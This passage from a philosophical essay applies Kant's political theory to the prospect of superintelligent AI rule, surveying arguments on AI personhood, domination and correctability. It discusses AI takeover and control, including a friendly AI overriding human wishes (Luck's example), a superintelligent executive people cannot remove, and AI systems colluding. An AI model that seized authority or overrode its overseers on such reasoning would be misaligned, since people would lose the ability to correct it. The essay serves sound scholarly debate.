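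Now suppose the system is a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI could in principle be a full member of political society. They start from Rawls's view that anyone capable of a sense of justice and a conception of the good counts as a person in matters of justice, and argue that neither capacity requires the ability to feel. They do not think current systems have these capacities, or that future ones will acquire them unless developers deliberately build them in. They also would not simply give artificial persons the same rights and duties as humans, since the two would differ in what makes them the same individual over time and in why they cooperate.

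If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, a future AI might deserve citizenship and perhaps be able to stand for election, but this would not entitle it to be the sole lawgiver. Kant held that not even his exalted Aeon would have a right to command while humans had only a duty to obey, and the same would apply to a superintelligent person.

Human deputies have to live under the laws they pass, and this safeguard would also be missing with an AI deputy. It is hard to say what it would mean for an AI to serve a prison sentence, and laws about illness, childbirth or military service would never apply to it. It could still consider these laws from the standpoint of the people they affect, as Kant expected kings to do for subjects much poorer than themselves, but the people would then rely entirely on its good judgement.

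### Whether a friendly master is still a master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory of freedom to reject superintelligent rule, however kind. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that computers in control of the world might keep us as pets, if we were lucky. Sparrow replies that a pet with a kind owner runs and plays only because the owner allows it. He thinks humanity would be unfree even if superintelligence were friendly, which is the goal that many people who worry about it concentrate on.

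Sparrow considers a system that would only carry out what people had decided, acting as an executive and not a legislature. Such a system is closer to Kant's republic than AI autocracy is, and he grants that the idea has some merit. But people could not stop a superintelligent executive that stopped following their decisions. For Sparrow, a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can check it, and their ultimate check is the capacity to overthrow it.

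Kant could not accept this argument as it stands, because he denies citizens any right to overthrow a government, even in a republic. But he can reach the same verdict about an AI executive, because in his republic the legislature may depose the head of the executive. An AI executive that no legislature could in practice remove would be subordinate to the law in name only.

Sparrow then asks whether it would help if the makers could guarantee that the system would never want to act against human interests. He thinks the system would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Only a system that *could not* act against them would leave them free, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

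Kant's argument about legislative authority at 6:313 depends on the same distinction, because he requires a lawgiver who is unable to wrong anyone. A machine incapable of making an unjust law would seem to meet this requirement just as well as a people deciding for itself, so on this point the argument from human weakness goes further than one might expect. But the machine's subjects would still be obeying laws they had not consented to, so they would lack the freedom of citizens.

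Luck answers Sparrow by applying Sparrow's argument to God. God could interfere with anyone at any time and nobody could depose Him, so people whom Sparrow convinces should apparently hope that God does not exist. Luck finds that all of Sparrow's reasons apply to God, so anyone who would like God to exist has to give up a premise. Luck proposes to amend the first, that we should want to be free, by adding that we should not want to be so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons.

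To support the change, Luck imagines that luxury has corrupted humanity and that humans plan to destroy every alien civilisation able to threaten them. A friendly AI prevents the attack. Luck thinks this future is plainly better than one in which the AI could not act against human wishes. He adds that parents dominate their children and ought to, though he accepts that adults are not in the same position as children.

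Kant can answer the comparison with God, since he makes God the only exception to equality. One can therefore welcome God's existence and still object to a machine's rule. The example of the aliens is harder to dismiss, because an attack on them would be a grave wrong and Kant allows coercion to prevent wrongs. That wrong gives the AI a good reason to stop the attack, but no reason to make the tax laws as well. Luck is not especially confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

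### Checking a ruler whose reasoning nobody can follow

Rost examines a much more modest arrangement than autocracy, in which a superintelligent system has one limited task, such as checking that states keep their treaties. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He then applies six conditions: the arrangement must be legitimate, it must be accountable, people must be able to correct it or shut it down, it must not dominate them, it must stay within its proper scope, and the wider system of government must survive if it fails.

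He finds that the system fails four of the six conditions structurally, in ways that would persist however people built it. Better institutions might remedy two of these failures. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits on the system's scope, and several systems that checked one another could prevent a single breakdown from becoming a catastrophe. He thinks the other two failures, of legitimacy and non-domination, call for political theory that does not yet exist. He expects the remaining two conditions, accountability and correction, to depend mainly on technical progress.

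Rost traces much of the trouble to an assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Legislators could not run a central bank, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a new one. If the governor explains himself badly, the other checks still work. With a superintelligent system, all the checks would weaken together, since each requires overseers who can judge the system's performance. Rost admits that standards drawn from democratic theory might seem certain to condemn such a ruler. He answers that they give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the standards do not condemn every unelected body, but not that they are the right ones for a ruler unlike any that has existed.

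This problem affects Kant's test less in one respect, because the test applies to the law and not to the reasoning behind it. Citizens could see that a short tax law exempted nobody even if they could not follow the economics. But they would struggle to judge a law whose fairness depended on effects that only the system could predict.

Free criticism would also help a superintelligent ruler less than it helps a king. The ruler might already have anticipated every objection, and could answer critics so skilfully that nobody could tell a sound reply from a merely persuasive one. People would still need to argue with one another to become fit to govern themselves, but their arguments would do little to guard against the ruler's mistakes.

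### One ruler for the whole world

Unlike Frederick II, a superintelligent ruler might have no neighbours to worry about. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controls a superintelligence could defeat any opposition. The likely result would be a global dictatorship, whether a democracy or a totalitarian state built the system.

Kant had a similar fear about universal monarchy. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:367), he preferred separate states, even at the risk of war, because he thought a universal monarchy would end in "soulless despotism". Kleingeld and Arthur Ripstein think he objected only to forming a world state by force. Fang replies in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* that Kant worried about how such a state would behave once it existed, even if it had formed voluntarily and had republican institutions.

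The first of Fang's two reasons is that a world state's decisions would be too remote from ordinary life. Kant thought people join the public debate that restrains rulers partly from love of honour and partly from self-interest. They would lose interest if they could not see how a global law affected them. Fang cites a review of research that found less political participation in larger communities. He doubts that technology will help, because people would lack the motive to take part and rulers have more reason than citizens to use new tools.

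The other reason is that a world state would have no rivals. Kant wrote in *Conjectural Beginning of Human History* (1786) that the danger of war was the only thing that still moderated despotism, because a strong state needs the wealth that free people produce. A world state could neglect its people's freedom without fear of a stronger neighbour.

A global AI ruler would not necessarily seem remote. It could explain a law to each person in his own language, show him what he would lose by it, and listen to his complaint for as long as he liked, which no subject of Frederick's could expect. But these conversations would be private, whereas in the public debate Kant had in mind, readers and writers correct one another. People who could each take their grievances straight to the ruler would have little reason to persuade their neighbours. Fang quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that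 a tyrant readily forgives his subjects for not loving him, provided they do not love one another.

The lack of rivals would matter even more than it does in Fang's world state. On Taylor's account, kings gave assemblies power because they needed money, largely for their armies. A ruler with no enemies would not need an army. If machines also did most of the work, it would not need taxpayers either, so it might face no pressure to reform even if it did have rivals, because it could compete with them by building more machines.

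A superintelligent ruler might also have no need of officials. Fang explains Kant's hopes for monarchy partly by the fact that a monarch cannot run a country alone. He has to give his officials public rules, which make even a private will more like law. A superintelligent system could run copies of itself in every office and would never have to write down its intentions for anyone else.

Defenders of a superintelligent ruler may say that, if benevolent, it would need no outside pressure because it would introduce a republic out of duty. That is true if its makers gave it the right values, but if they failed even slightly, nothing else would push it toward a republic. Several systems would be safer than one, and Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments hand over power only if leading AI models from different companies agree on the plan, with investigators watching for collusion. Such systems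 might restrain one another, but they would have a reason to share power with the people only if they needed something that the people could refuse them.
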